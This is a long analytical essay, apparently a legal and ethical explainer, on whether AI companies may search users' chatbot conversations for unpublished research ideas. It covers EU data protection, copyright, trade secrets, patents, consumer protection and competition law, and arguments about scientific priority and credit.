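Even people who follow these matters closely disagree about what the settings do. In online discussions of Thom's case, some treated his late opt-out as the decisive mistake, while others replied that turning off training doesn't stop analysis. This disagreement makes it hard to assume that a typical user has knowingly agreed to everything the terms allow, though it doesn't show how common such misunderstandings are.

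If the mathematician read more carefully, she could learn to opt out before she starts, avoid rating answers and keep her drafts out of shared GPTs. But even if she read every page, she would not find a clear answer to whether OpenAI may use software to search her chats for new mathematics.

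## What does the law allow?

Suppose a company searches its stored chats, finds the mathematician's lemma in her consumer account, and publishes a theorem built on it without mentioning her. Suppose also that she can prove this happened, which would be hard in practice. Nothing public suggests that any company has done this. The terms she accepted don't clearly forbid what the company did, so she has to rely on general law, which protects her chat much better than the idea in it.

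### Data protection

If she lives in the EU, the company has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Her chat almost certainly qualifies. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a trainee accountant's exam answers were his personal data, partly because they reflected how he thought, and a draft proof reflects its writer's thinking at least as well.

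The lemma itself probably stops being her personal data once the company puts it in a paper without her name, because it is then just a statement about numbers. In 2014 the same court held that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. So the mathematician could object to the search of her chats, but she couldn't use her right to erasure to have the theorem withdrawn.

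Her best argument against the search is purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not collect personal data for one purpose and reuse it for an incompatible one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five things the company has to consider:

- **The link between the purposes.** She wanted help with a proof, and the company wanted a theorem of its own. That is a weak link.
- **The context, including the relationship between the two sides.** A customer who asks a chatbot to check a step has little reason to expect its maker to compete with her.
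- **The nature of the data.** This favours the company, because the law gives extra protection to data about things like health and religion, but not to mathematics.
- **The consequences for her.** She permanently loses the chance to publish first.
- **The safeguards.** De-identifying the chat wouldn't stop the company from publishing before her.

The search would probably fail this test, even though the company's privacy policy mentions research as a purpose. The GDPR requires purposes to be "specified" and "explicit", and in 2013 the EU's data protection authorities gave "future research" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. They were interpreting an older law with the same wording.

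The company has a better argument under the research exemption. The GDPR treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, and its preamble says research should be read broadly enough to include privately funded work. Since proving a theorem is research, the exemption, read literally, would give more freedom to a company that mines chats for mathematics than to one that mines them for product ideas, which seems the wrong way round.

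A court might well reject that reading. The usual example of such reuse is a study of old hospital records, where the patients aren't competing with the researchers. Even if the exemption applied, the company would still need a legal ground for the search, most likely its legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against hers. It would also have to tell her before reusing her data for a new purpose, so a secret search would break the rules even if the research itself were allowed.

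She could complain to a data protection authority, which can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. She could also sue for compensation, but she would have to show that the unlawful search caused her loss, and a court may find it hard to put a monetary value on being first. Her cheapest option is an access request. The company would have to give her a copy of her data and tell her what it has used the data for, though it may leave out copies it can no longer link to her.

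The United States has no general federal law like this. California's privacy law restricts companies to uses of personal data that fit what consumers reasonably expect, but individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. They depend on the state's regulators to enforce the rest.

### How the EU's rules may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would make research reuse count as compatible regardless of the five-part test, and would widen the definition of scientific research. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that large commercial projects, including AI development, could then use exemptions meant for research in the public interest.

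The Commission also wanted data to stop counting as personal for any company that could not itself identify the person. That change might have removed many de-identified chats from the GDPR's scope. The EU's two data protection bodies urged lawmakers to reject it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have since dropped much of this. Their first compromise removed the changes to both definitions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By late May they had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, by Truth on the Market's count in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council announced its final negotiating position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus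 negotiating stance*.

The states were more generous to companies on research. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), repeats that research reuse needs no compatibility test. It would also excuse a company from telling each person about the reuse if doing so would seriously impair the research. The company would still have to protect people's interests in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. A company racing to prove a theorem could argue that telling a user who is closer to a proof would seriously impair its research. But under the draft, research should also follow the ethical standards of its field and avoid harming the people involved. A company that secretly took a user's unpublished lemma would have trouble meeting either condition.

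The same draft also covers access requests. The Commission had proposed letting companies refuse a request if someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might accuse a mathematician of this if she were gathering evidence for a priority dispute. The Council's version would require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, which is much harder when someone only wants to know what happened to her chats.

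The most vocal dispute is about AI training. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the Council's position would let companies train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, though people would keep a right to object. The privacy group noyb opposes this, arguing in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would become lawful, including the use of chats from decades ago.

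If noyb is right, a company might claim that using a language model to search old chats for lemmas is also "in the context of AI". That would be harder to argue under the June draft, which covers the development and deployment of AI systems. Companies would also still have to meet the regulation's other requirements, including purpose limitation. So the reform would make it much easier to justify training on the mathematician's chat, but wouldn't obviously make it lawful to search the chat for results to publish.

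None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree on its own position in February 2027, and it can't start negotiating with the Council until it does.

### Copyright

Copyright does little to protect a user's research ideas. It covers the way someone expresses an idea and leaves the idea itself free for anyone to use. US copyright law excludes any "idea", "method of operation" or "discovery", and TRIPS, the main international treaty on trade in intellectual property, excludes "mathematical concepts as such".

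She could bring a copyright claim if the company's paper copied two pages of her explanation, but she would have no claim if its staff or its model rewrote the argument in their own notation. The same applies to the machine-learning researcher, because copyright protects her code but not the training method it implements.

Copyright therefore fits cases where a model repeats a user's text much better than cases where a company searches chats for ideas. Authors and newspapers are suing over a separate question, whether companies need permission to copy protected text for training. A user who has accepted terms that allow training has a weaker case than those plaintiffs.

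### Are chats confidential?

Her position under trade-secret law, patent law and the law of confidence depends partly on whether she shared the lemma in confidence. The most relevant ruling comes from a criminal case in New York. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence. FBI agents then seized about 31 documents recording those chats, and he claimed attorney-client privilege protected them.

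Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's chats with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had not gone to it for legal advice on his lawyer's instructions. Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collects their inputs and Claude's answers, uses them for training, and may disclose them to third parties such as regulators. He quoted a New York ruling in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, which held that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily gave a company that keeps them in the normal course of business.

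Rakoff cited a policy from February 2025, six months before Anthropic began asking consumers for general permission to train on their chats, which weakens the point about training. But Anthropic's right to disclose data to others was enough to support his conclusion.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Heppner ruling extends. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that using AI for legal work does not automatically give up privilege, since the court applied its ordinary rules to these particular facts. Judge Rakoff wrote that the answer might have been different if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, business tools with promises of confidentiality may also be treated differently, and the court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* protected work that a party had prepared with AI.

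Courts interpret privilege narrowly because it keeps evidence from them. They don't have that reason to be strict with a mathematician who wants to stop a company from using her work, although any company she sued would cite *Heppner*.

### Trade secrets

Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The EU's rules are similar. A drug target or a new training method could easily have that kind of value, but a lemma about prime numbers may not. The federal law also requires a connection to a product or service. The mathematician could therefore lose her case however carefully she had stored her work.

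The biologist with a drug target would have a stronger case, and the dispute would then be over whether the biologist took reasonable measures to keep the target secret. In 1984 the US Supreme Court wrote that someone who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. The company would argue that a user does this by typing a secret into a consumer chatbot whose terms allow staff to read it and the company to train models on it.

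She could reasonably reply that companies keep trade secrets in email and online storage all the time, and nobody thinks that gives the provider the right to exploit them. The law also covers secrets that someone received under a duty to limit their use, and she could argue that a company's promise to open chats only for listed reasons creates such a duty. Turning off training before she typed anything in would help show that she took care to protect her secrets. With a business account she would hardly need these arguments, because the contract makes her content confidential.

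Trade-secret law also treats mining and training differently. A company that searches for her target and then develops the drug has used the secret knowingly. If a model learns the same target in training and suggests it to one of the company's biologists, the company may not know, or have reason to know, where the suggestion came from. The law generally requires such knowledge, or reason to know, before it holds a company liable, and it always allows independent discovery.

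If she won, the court could order the company to stop using the secret and to pay her what she lost or what it gained. If the misuse was wilful, the court could award her up to twice that amount in addition.

### Patents

Nobody can patent a theorem, though a patent may cover a practical method that uses one. An invention has to be new when its inventor applies for a patent, so the worry for a biologist or an engineer is that typing an invention into a chatbot could make it public.

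In the United States this risk looks small. The test is roughly whether interested members of the public could have found the information, and they can't search somebody else's chats. An inventor also has a year to apply for a patent after she, or anyone who got the invention from her, discloses it, so she would still have time to file if the company published her method.

Europe is stricter. The European Patent Office can treat information as public once one person who is free to share it has been able to get and understand it. Whether a contractor who reviews chats is free to share them depends on what the contractor has signed, and probably on what the company has promised the user. Reviewers normally work under confidentiality agreements, which should help keep the chats from counting as public. There doesn't seem to be a reported decision about a chatbot yet.

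Europe has no general grace period either. If the company published the invention, the inventor could still apply for a patent within six months, but she would have to show an "evident abuse" of her rights. That should be easier to show if the company deliberately mined her chats than if a model repeated her method to a stranger.

A company could not validly patent an invention it found in a user's chat, because the company didn't invent it. If the company filed first in the United States, the user could challenge the application by proving that she had thought of the whole invention and communicated it to the company. Her dated transcript would be excellent evidence of both. A user who deletes a chat to protect an idea may also delete the proof that it was hers, which is a good reason to save a copy first.

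### Ideas offered in confidence

Some courts protect ideas that copyright does not. The best-known American case is *Desny v. Wilder*, decided in California in 1956. Victor Desny, a writer, telephoned the film director Billy Wilder's office and told Wilder's secretary the story of a man trapped in a cave, saying he expected payment if Wilder used it. Wilder's studio then made a film on the same subject. The state's supreme court held that such a conversation can create an implied contract to pay for an idea, provided the listener knew the condition before hearing the idea and could have declined to listen.

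Chat users don't fit this well. The mathematician didn't offer her lemma for sale, and the company had no real chance to decline it, because its software accepts whatever people type. Adding "you may use this only if you pay me" to a prompt is unlikely to help, because she has already agreed to written terms on how the company may use her content, and courts rarely imply a contract that contradicts a written one on the same subject.

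English law looks more promising for her. Since a 1968 dispute about the design of a moped engine, English judges have asked whether the information was confidential in nature, whether the recipient got it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and whether the recipient used it without permission. Unpublished mathematics can pass the first test even if nobody would pay for it. For the second, a judge asks whether a reasonable person in the company's position would have realised that she was sharing it in confidence.

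A researcher who sued could point out that AI companies advertise their products to researchers and promise to restrict who reads the chats. The company would point to its terms and to any warning it gives against typing in confidential information. Google's warning is unusually clear, so a Gemini user would have a harder time winning than someone whose chatbot provider offered reassurances about privacy. Even if she won, the researcher would most likely get only money.

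### Getting the evidence

All these claims depend on her proving what the company did. The company has most of the evidence, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can force it to share any. American courts have ordered this kind of disclosure on a large scale.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to the *New York Times* and other news publishers suing it over copyright. She refused to reconsider in December (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers' articles and hand over only those, but Judge Sidney Stein rejected that alternative and upheld the order in January 2026 (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

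According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026), Wang thought three safeguards were enough to protect users. OpenAI would hand over 20 million logs instead of tens of billions, and it would de-identify them first. A court order would also limit how the publishers could use the logs, which is the safeguard that matters most for an unpublished idea.

Any one user's risk was small, because the sample took 20 million of at least 10 billion logs, or no more than one in 500. OpenAI has said that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, so it should contain nothing from the months before the 2026 disputes. But under the ruling, strangers can end up reading a user's chats because of a lawsuit she has nothing to do with, and she can't prevent this by changing her settings. Deleting a chat helps only if the company has actually erased it by then.

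The order is encouraging for a researcher who wants to sue. If a court will make OpenAI produce 20 million conversations to help decide a copyright defence, it could plausibly make a company produce the access records for one account. But an American court can dismiss her case before any exchange of evidence if her complaint doesn't state facts that make the accusation plausible. A similar method and suspicious timing may not be enough when published papers could explain both. OpenAI's US terms also send most consumer disputes to arbitration, where parties usually have to disclose less.

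### Consumer protection

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking promises about their data. In January 2024, FTC staff warned in a post called *Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments* that an AI company may break the law if it promises not to use customers' data for undisclosed purposes, such as training, and then does so. This applies wherever the company makes the promise, so a help page could be as binding as the terms of use. The staff added that a company selling access to its models can learn competitively sensitive information about its business customers, and that misusing it could also break competition law.

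The ban on unfair or deceptive practices fits the mathematician's case better than most of the law discussed so far, because it applies no matter who owns the idea. If a company promised that staff would open chats only for listed reasons, and staff then opened hers to look for mathematics, the FTC could call that deceptive. The case would be harder to make if the company used software to search her chats and had promised nothing about software. The FTC could still argue that the practice was unfair, or that the company had misled users by not disclosing it.

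She can't bring such a case herself, because only the FTC can enforce this law. California's own law against unfair business practices lets individuals sue, but only if they have lost money or property, and a lost claim to priority may not count as either.

The FTC's remedies don't suit her case very well either. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The FTC could order an AI company to delete a model in the same way, but that wouldn't make a theorem secret again once mathematicians had read it.

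In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. In reviewing the privacy policies, the agency could also ask how the companies use stored chats. Nothing public suggests that it is investigating whether they search chats for research ideas, and a subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

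### When a platform competes with its users

European regulators have already dealt with a similar accusation under competition law. Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells its own goods there. In 2020 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon was using non-public data about those sellers, such as their orders and revenues, to make its own retail decisions. Amazon could see which products were selling well without taking the risk of trying them out itself.

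Amazon disputed this, and the case ended in December 2022 without a finding that it had broken the law. Amazon promised that for five years neither its staff nor its automated tools would use non-public data about independent sellers in its competing retail business.

A similar promise from an AI company would address most of the mathematician's worries. But the Commission had a case against Amazon because it suspected Amazon of abusing a dominant market position. An AI company that publishes one mathematician's theorem hasn't obviously harmed competition in any market. The founder would have a better argument if a dominant chatbot company repeatedly launched products that its customers had described in their chats.

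The EU has since written a general version of the rule into the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Under Article 6(2), a "gatekeeper" may not use non-public data that its business users or their customers generate on its platform to compete with those business users. Nobody has to prove harm to competition. The rule applies only to platforms that the European Commission has designated. There were 23 of them, according to its annual report for 2025. None of these is a stand-alone AI chatbot.

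On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, which is a separate law from the DMA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation requires risk assessments and independent audits of ChatGPT's search function, but it does not stop OpenAI from competing with its users. A month earlier, Bonini (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU's sights* that ChatGPT might become a gatekeeper under the DMA. He probably confused the two laws, since his article was about ChatGPT and Roblox passing a user threshold, and the Commission soon designated both under the Digital Services Act.

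Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DMA doesn't list generative AI among the services it covers. It does list search engines and virtual assistants, and the Commission could try to treat a chatbot as either. Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer consider a gatekeeper designation far-fetched. Crofts (2026) reports in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that large technology companies were already giving the Commission user numbers for their AI assistants in June. But Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that the Commission, in its first review of the DMA in April, favoured enforcing the existing rules over extending them to AI.

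As far as is publicly known, Article 6(2) does not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app today. It may apply to AI features inside a designated service, such as the AI answers in Google Search. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, the article would still protect only business users, meaning people who use a platform to offer goods or services to others. That could include a founder whose app runs inside ChatGPT, but not a mathematician who asks it to check her lemma.

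## Is it wrong to take up an idea found in a user's chat?

If a company took the lemma from the mathematician's chat and published it first, it might well face no penalty, but that wouldn't make it right. Most of the arguments for letting the company do this defend its freedom to work on the same theorem, which few people dispute. They do much less to justify looking in her chat for the proof.

### Nobody owns an idea

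Nobody can own a fact about prime numbers, and anyone may use what nobody owns, so the company may use the lemma. The sociologist Robert Merton described scientists' own version of this rule in a 1942 essay, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*. He wrote that discoveries come out of collaboration and belong to the whole community, and that a scientist can claim only recognition for having made them.

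The argument is weakest in assuming that people may use what nobody owns, however they got it. Nobody owns the fact that a patient has diabetes, but her doctor still isn't allowed to tell her employer. Merton's account doesn't help the company much either. He describes scientists as giving up their findings by publishing them and getting recognition in return, and the mathematician hasn't published yet. If the company uses her lemma without naming her, it denies her that recognition, which Merton thought was the only thing she could claim.

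In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) uses the point about ownership to argue against AI companies. Williams treats the scientific literature as a commons, like the shared farmland of preindustrial England. Enclosure turned that farmland into private property between about 1600 and 1800, and Williams argues that AI now makes it feasible to do something similar to the literature.

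The article is about published work, but the worry applies to some chats too. If the company published the lemma, everyone could at least use it. But if it found the biologist's drug target and kept it secret while developing the drug, it would be relying on the rule that nobody owns ideas to keep an idea for itself.

### Earlier discovery benefits everyone

Knowledge does more good the sooner people have it, and a company with thousands of agents can often finish a project much faster than its user can. One could argue that the company should therefore finish it. This argument is a serious one in medicine. If the biologist's target leads to a treatment two years earlier, some people will live who would otherwise have died, and her wish to publish first seems minor by comparison.

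But the company could usually get the same benefit by writing to her and offering its computing power. It would need to use the idea without her consent only if she refused, and even then it could credit her.

Mining chats for ideas would also be most tempting when it benefits the public least. A lemma is most useful to a rival when its author has nearly finished proving her theorem, so the public would have had the theorem within a few months anyway. Using her lemma would get the result out slightly sooner, but she would permanently lose credit for proving it first.

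In pure mathematics, an early answer may not do much good. On September 3, 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that a proof either way would not radically change weather or climate models. People who simulate fluids, he wrote, already know well what their methods can and can't do. He had hoped that solving the problem with AI's help would also prepare the next round of progress, but he now feared that a solution generated mainly by AI would spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

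Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, thinks this is true of mathematics in general. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that usefulness can't be separated from understanding, because people without understanding can't work out what they need to ask.

Other mathematicians put more value on answers. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. He sees machine-checked proofs as more material to build on. Timothy Gowers's *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) describes a spectrum from people who mainly want to understand to people who mainly want to solve problems, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. If Nguyen is right, an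 early answer is well worth having, but the company still didn't need to get it from her chat.

### Every trade learns from its customers

A chatbot company does nothing wrong by studying its chats, because it is learning from its customers as an accountant does. An accountant who has watched 50 restaurants fail gives better advice to the next one, and nobody thinks this wrongs the earlier clients.

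This is a good defence of much that companies do with transcripts, such as finding out that a chatbot's code deletes rows from spreadsheets. But the accountant learns how to be a better accountant. Publishing the lemma is much closer to him opening a restaurant with a client's recipes. He would also have learned those from a customer, but few people would defend him.

The machine-learning researcher's training method is a harder case, because using it would help the company serve its other customers. But suppose one of the restaurants had written its own bookkeeping software, better than anything on the market. If the accountant copied it, he would be taking it from the restaurant, even though it would help him serve his other clients better.

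### The user agreed

The mathematician accepted terms that let the company use her chats for research, so she can't complain if it does.

Even if a court read "research" broadly enough for the contract to cover her lemma, she might not have known she was agreeing to that. The company could easily ask her whether it may search her chats for unpublished results and publish them before she does. If it expects nearly everyone to say no, it can't rely much on agreement based on one word in a privacy policy.

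Consent is still the only one of the five arguments that could fully justify mining. A retired mathematician might be delighted to have a company finish her old problems. If the company asks her plainly and she agrees, it doesn't wrong her, although it might wrong a co-author it didn't ask.

### The models would get there anyway

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, expects AI to make many discoveries before scientists do, whether or not anyone looks at their chats. He thinks people have already built up enough knowledge for AI agents to keep making discoveries without seeing any scientist's private data, the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* reported in October 2026. As the models get better at reasoning, scientists may repeatedly find that an AI has already made the discovery they were working towards.

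Irving was explaining why a scientist who has been beaten to a result shouldn't assume that her unpublished work leaked. To argue from this that taking an idea from a user's chat is permissible, one must also assume that doing so does no harm if the taker would soon have had the idea anyway.

There is good evidence that models can reach unpublished results by themselves. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out the way a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, Google's AI system ranked it first among its own hypotheses after about two days. Penadés was surprised and asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't. But his team had published some of the pieces in 2023, so the system had less left to work out than the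 team had when it started.

Scientific American reports a similar surprise among cryptographers. An MIT graduate student and two professors in California submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, and both papers credited OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. The most likely explanation is that the model led them to the same proof.

People were independently making the same discoveries long before AI. Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal case in science, and he and Elinor Barber had studied 264 examples.

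The company may well be right that it would have found the lemma eventually. But if that would have taken until June and the mathematician would have published in March, reading her chat could let the company publish first. The argument also gives the company no reason to read users' chats, because the surer it is that its models don't need them, the less it loses by leaving them alone.

However, the models may still need good questions. In another post, on September 8, Tao (2026) called identifying a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource". Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the AI start-up Adaption, told reporters that AI agents are still not good at asking the questions that lead to discoveries. If Tao and Hooker are right, a list of what good mathematicians are working on could be worth more to a company than their proofs, and its models would be much less likely to come up with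 the list on their own than the proofs.

### She shared it to get help

The mathematician gave the company her proof so that its chatbot could check a step. Someone who accepts information for one purpose shouldn't use it for another that harms the person who gave it. Publishing the lemma before she does would harm her, so it would be wrong for the company to do it, even though nobody owns the lemma.

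The best-known account of why the purpose matters is by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Privacy in Context* (2010) argues that people who care about privacy want information to move according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it, more than they want secrecy. Nissenbaum calls this contextual integrity. She describes each movement of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it moves. If a patient tells her doctor about a drinking problem and the doctor tells her employer, the recipient and the terms have changed even though the information is the same.

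Mining chats also changes who receives the information and what it is used for, even if the user's name is removed from the transcript. The mathematician shared her proof to get help, expecting only a chatbot and perhaps a reviewer to see it, but a research team receives it and uses it to compete with her.

Nissenbaum's theory doesn't fit perfectly, because she was writing about personal information and a lemma isn't personal. Chatbots are also so new that their norms are still unsettled. But the scientists Liao and colleagues studied mostly brought ChatGPT their own ideas and questions, much as they would bring them to a colleague. Most mathematicians would be appalled if a colleague listened to their idea, told them a step looked fine and then rushed to publish it.

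Nissenbaum allows a new practice to break an old norm if the practice better serves the purposes of the setting. The company could say that science exists to make discoveries and that mining chats speeds them up. It would then have to explain why it couldn't have asked the mathematician.

### Does the company owe her loyalty?

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, would turn the user's expectation into a legal duty. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he compares online companies to doctors and lawyers, who are fiduciaries, which means they must legally act in their clients' interests. These professionals invite clients to trust them, and clients have to tell them sensitive things and can't easily check what they do.

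Balkin thinks users are in much the same position with companies that collect their data as patients are with doctors, so the companies should owe them duties of care and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's. If a lawyer learns that a client plans to buy a plot of land, the lawyer can't buy it first. Even a fairly light duty of loyalty would probably stop an AI company from publishing a lemma it found in a user's chat before the user does.

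Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen doubt that this would work. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they point out that directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. Unlike doctors, who don't make their living by acting against their patients' interests, Facebook earns most of its money from advertising that depends on watching people. They also worry that talk of loyalty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as using competition law to change how these companies do business.

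Khan and Pozen's point about advertising is weaker for a chatbot that users pay for. Their point about shareholders still applies, because a famous theorem is good publicity and shareholders gain from it whoever had the idea. But they are criticising the duty of loyalty as a remedy, not suggesting that companies may betray their users. A law that separated the chatbot business from the research business would protect the mathematician better than that duty, but it would be drastic, since the same research improves the chatbot.

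### The company can see her work and finish it first

Rival scientists usually know little about each other's unfinished work, and none of them can finish overnight. A company that searches users' chats can see the mathematician's work without showing her its own, and it can put thousands of agents on the last step. It would be wrong for the company to finish before her by using an advantage it has only because she is its customer.

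Money alone doesn't make a race unfair, since large laboratories have always competed with small ones. But OpenAI's computing power makes its access to her work much more dangerous. A human rival who read her draft might need months to complete the theorem, and in that time she might hear about it and hurry. OpenAI's agents needed only days for Navier–Stokes.

Tao complains in the September 8 post that AI companies refuse to disclose their negative results or how they reached their solutions. Users' chats contain many negative results, because they record every approach a mathematician tried and gave up. A company that searched those chats would learn which approaches to skip, but the mathematician still wouldn't know which ones its agents had tried without success.

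The company can fairly reply that it can't drop a problem whenever a user mentions it. Otherwise, anyone could stop it from working on P versus NP by mentioning the problem in a chat. So the unfairness is a reason to keep the company's researchers from reading her chats, but it doesn't oblige them to avoid working on the same problem.

### She loses priority and credit

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Merton asked why even modest scientists fight so bitterly over who was first. He mainly blamed the norms of science rather than scientists' egos. Scientists must produce original work and are expected to give it away, and their main reward is recognition. Charles Darwin told a friend that he rather hated the idea of writing for priority, but would certainly be vexed if anyone published his ideas before him.

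If recognition is the mathematician's main reward for years of work, then a company that publishes her lemma first wrongs her by taking that reward without her agreement. Thanking her in the paper would give some of it back. That might satisfy a professor, but it wouldn't much help a doctoral student who needs a first theorem to get a job.

One reply is that she loses so much only because of how mathematicians give credit, and they could change that. Grant Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes giving new and compelling explanations the sort of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, is blunter in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He finds it strange that institutions rewarded output for decades and now blame machines for producing it so efficiently.

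The company also can't take away what she learned. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed. But he discovered that if you write down the cubes, take the differences between neighbours, and keep taking differences of the results, you reach a row in which every number is 6. When he was taught about difference sequences years later, he understood them much better because he had found them himself.

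This is true, but she can't put it on a job application. As long as hiring committees count theorems, a company can't use the prospect of reform to excuse the loss. Sanderson's proposal would also protect her less than it seems, because her chats contain her explanations as well as her proofs.

The user's loss of priority can't be the whole objection to mining her chats for ideas. She would lose just as much if a stranger independently proved her lemma first, and the stranger would have done nothing wrong.

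### Researchers will stop sharing

Science depends on people telling each other about unfinished work. If a company may use any idea it finds in users' chats, researchers will share less to protect themselves, and everyone will be worse off, including people who never used a chatbot.

Tao's post of September 8 is the best-known warning of this kind, though it is about rumours, not chats. He argues that AI has flattened the differences in difficulty between problems in many areas, so mathematicians can no longer use difficulty to find the promising ones. He adds that there is no clear line between what AI can and can't yet solve, partly because companies don't publish their failures. Good problems have therefore become scarce, he argues, and even a rumour that someone is working on one can prompt a huge AI effort before the original project reaches its potential. He writes that "the incentives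 may now be pointing in the direction of no longer sharing" promising research directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists described what such secrecy would damage. They call students and ideas the most precious resources of their profession. Mathematicians spread ideas through talks, private discussions and careful write-ups that connect them to earlier work by others, all of which takes time. AI companies often announce solutions so quickly that there is no time to cite that work properly, which the medallists say "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They also warn that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

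The letter doesn't mention users' chats, and it would apply equally to a company that had never read a user's chat. More than 7,200 people had signed it by September 16, so the unease is widespread, but the signatures don't show how many signers have changed what they share.

A few scientists say they now share less with AI tools. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproduction at the University of Münster, uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces variable names with generic labels so that they reveal nothing about her experiments. Samuel Mehr, who studies hearing at the University of Auckland, forbids students in his lab to upload protected information to commercial language models. But 98% of the scientists who answered the survey by Liao and colleagues expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were probably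 keener on AI than most scientists, but people who expect that much from a tool won't readily stop using it.

The strongest reply is that banning companies from mining chats wouldn't remove the incentive Tao describes, since a company can also hear about a promising problem at a conference and set its agents to work on it the same afternoon. A ban would still protect a particularly useful kind of sharing, in which a researcher tests a half-formed idea before she is ready to show it to people. But it would work only if researchers believed the company was following it, and even a company that has never mined chats can lose their trust if it can't show them that it hasn't.

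### Would a referee be allowed to do it?

Science already has a rule for people who see a rival's unpublished work because their job requires it. When a mathematician submits a paper, the journal's editor sends it to referees, who judge whether it is correct and worth publishing. The best referees often work on the same problem, so they also have the most to gain from stealing the work.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, says in its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* that referees must keep the manuscript confidential and may not use what they learn from it for their own or anyone else's advantage. They shouldn't agree to review a paper just to see it, and they should decline if they are preparing a very similar one.

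The US government's definition of research misconduct supports the same rule. It includes plagiarism, defined as appropriating "another person's ideas, processes, results, or words without giving appropriate credit", and explicitly covers people who review research. A referee who steals a proof and rewrites it in his own notation would be a plagiarist, even though he would be safe from a copyright claim.

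The definition applies only to research with federal funding, which an AI company's own project may not have. It also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so it would fit staff who searched for the lemma much better than staff whose model learned it in training. Finally, it covers only taking ideas without giving credit. A company that took the lemma and named the mathematician might not be plagiarising, though a referee who did that would still be breaking the journals' rule.

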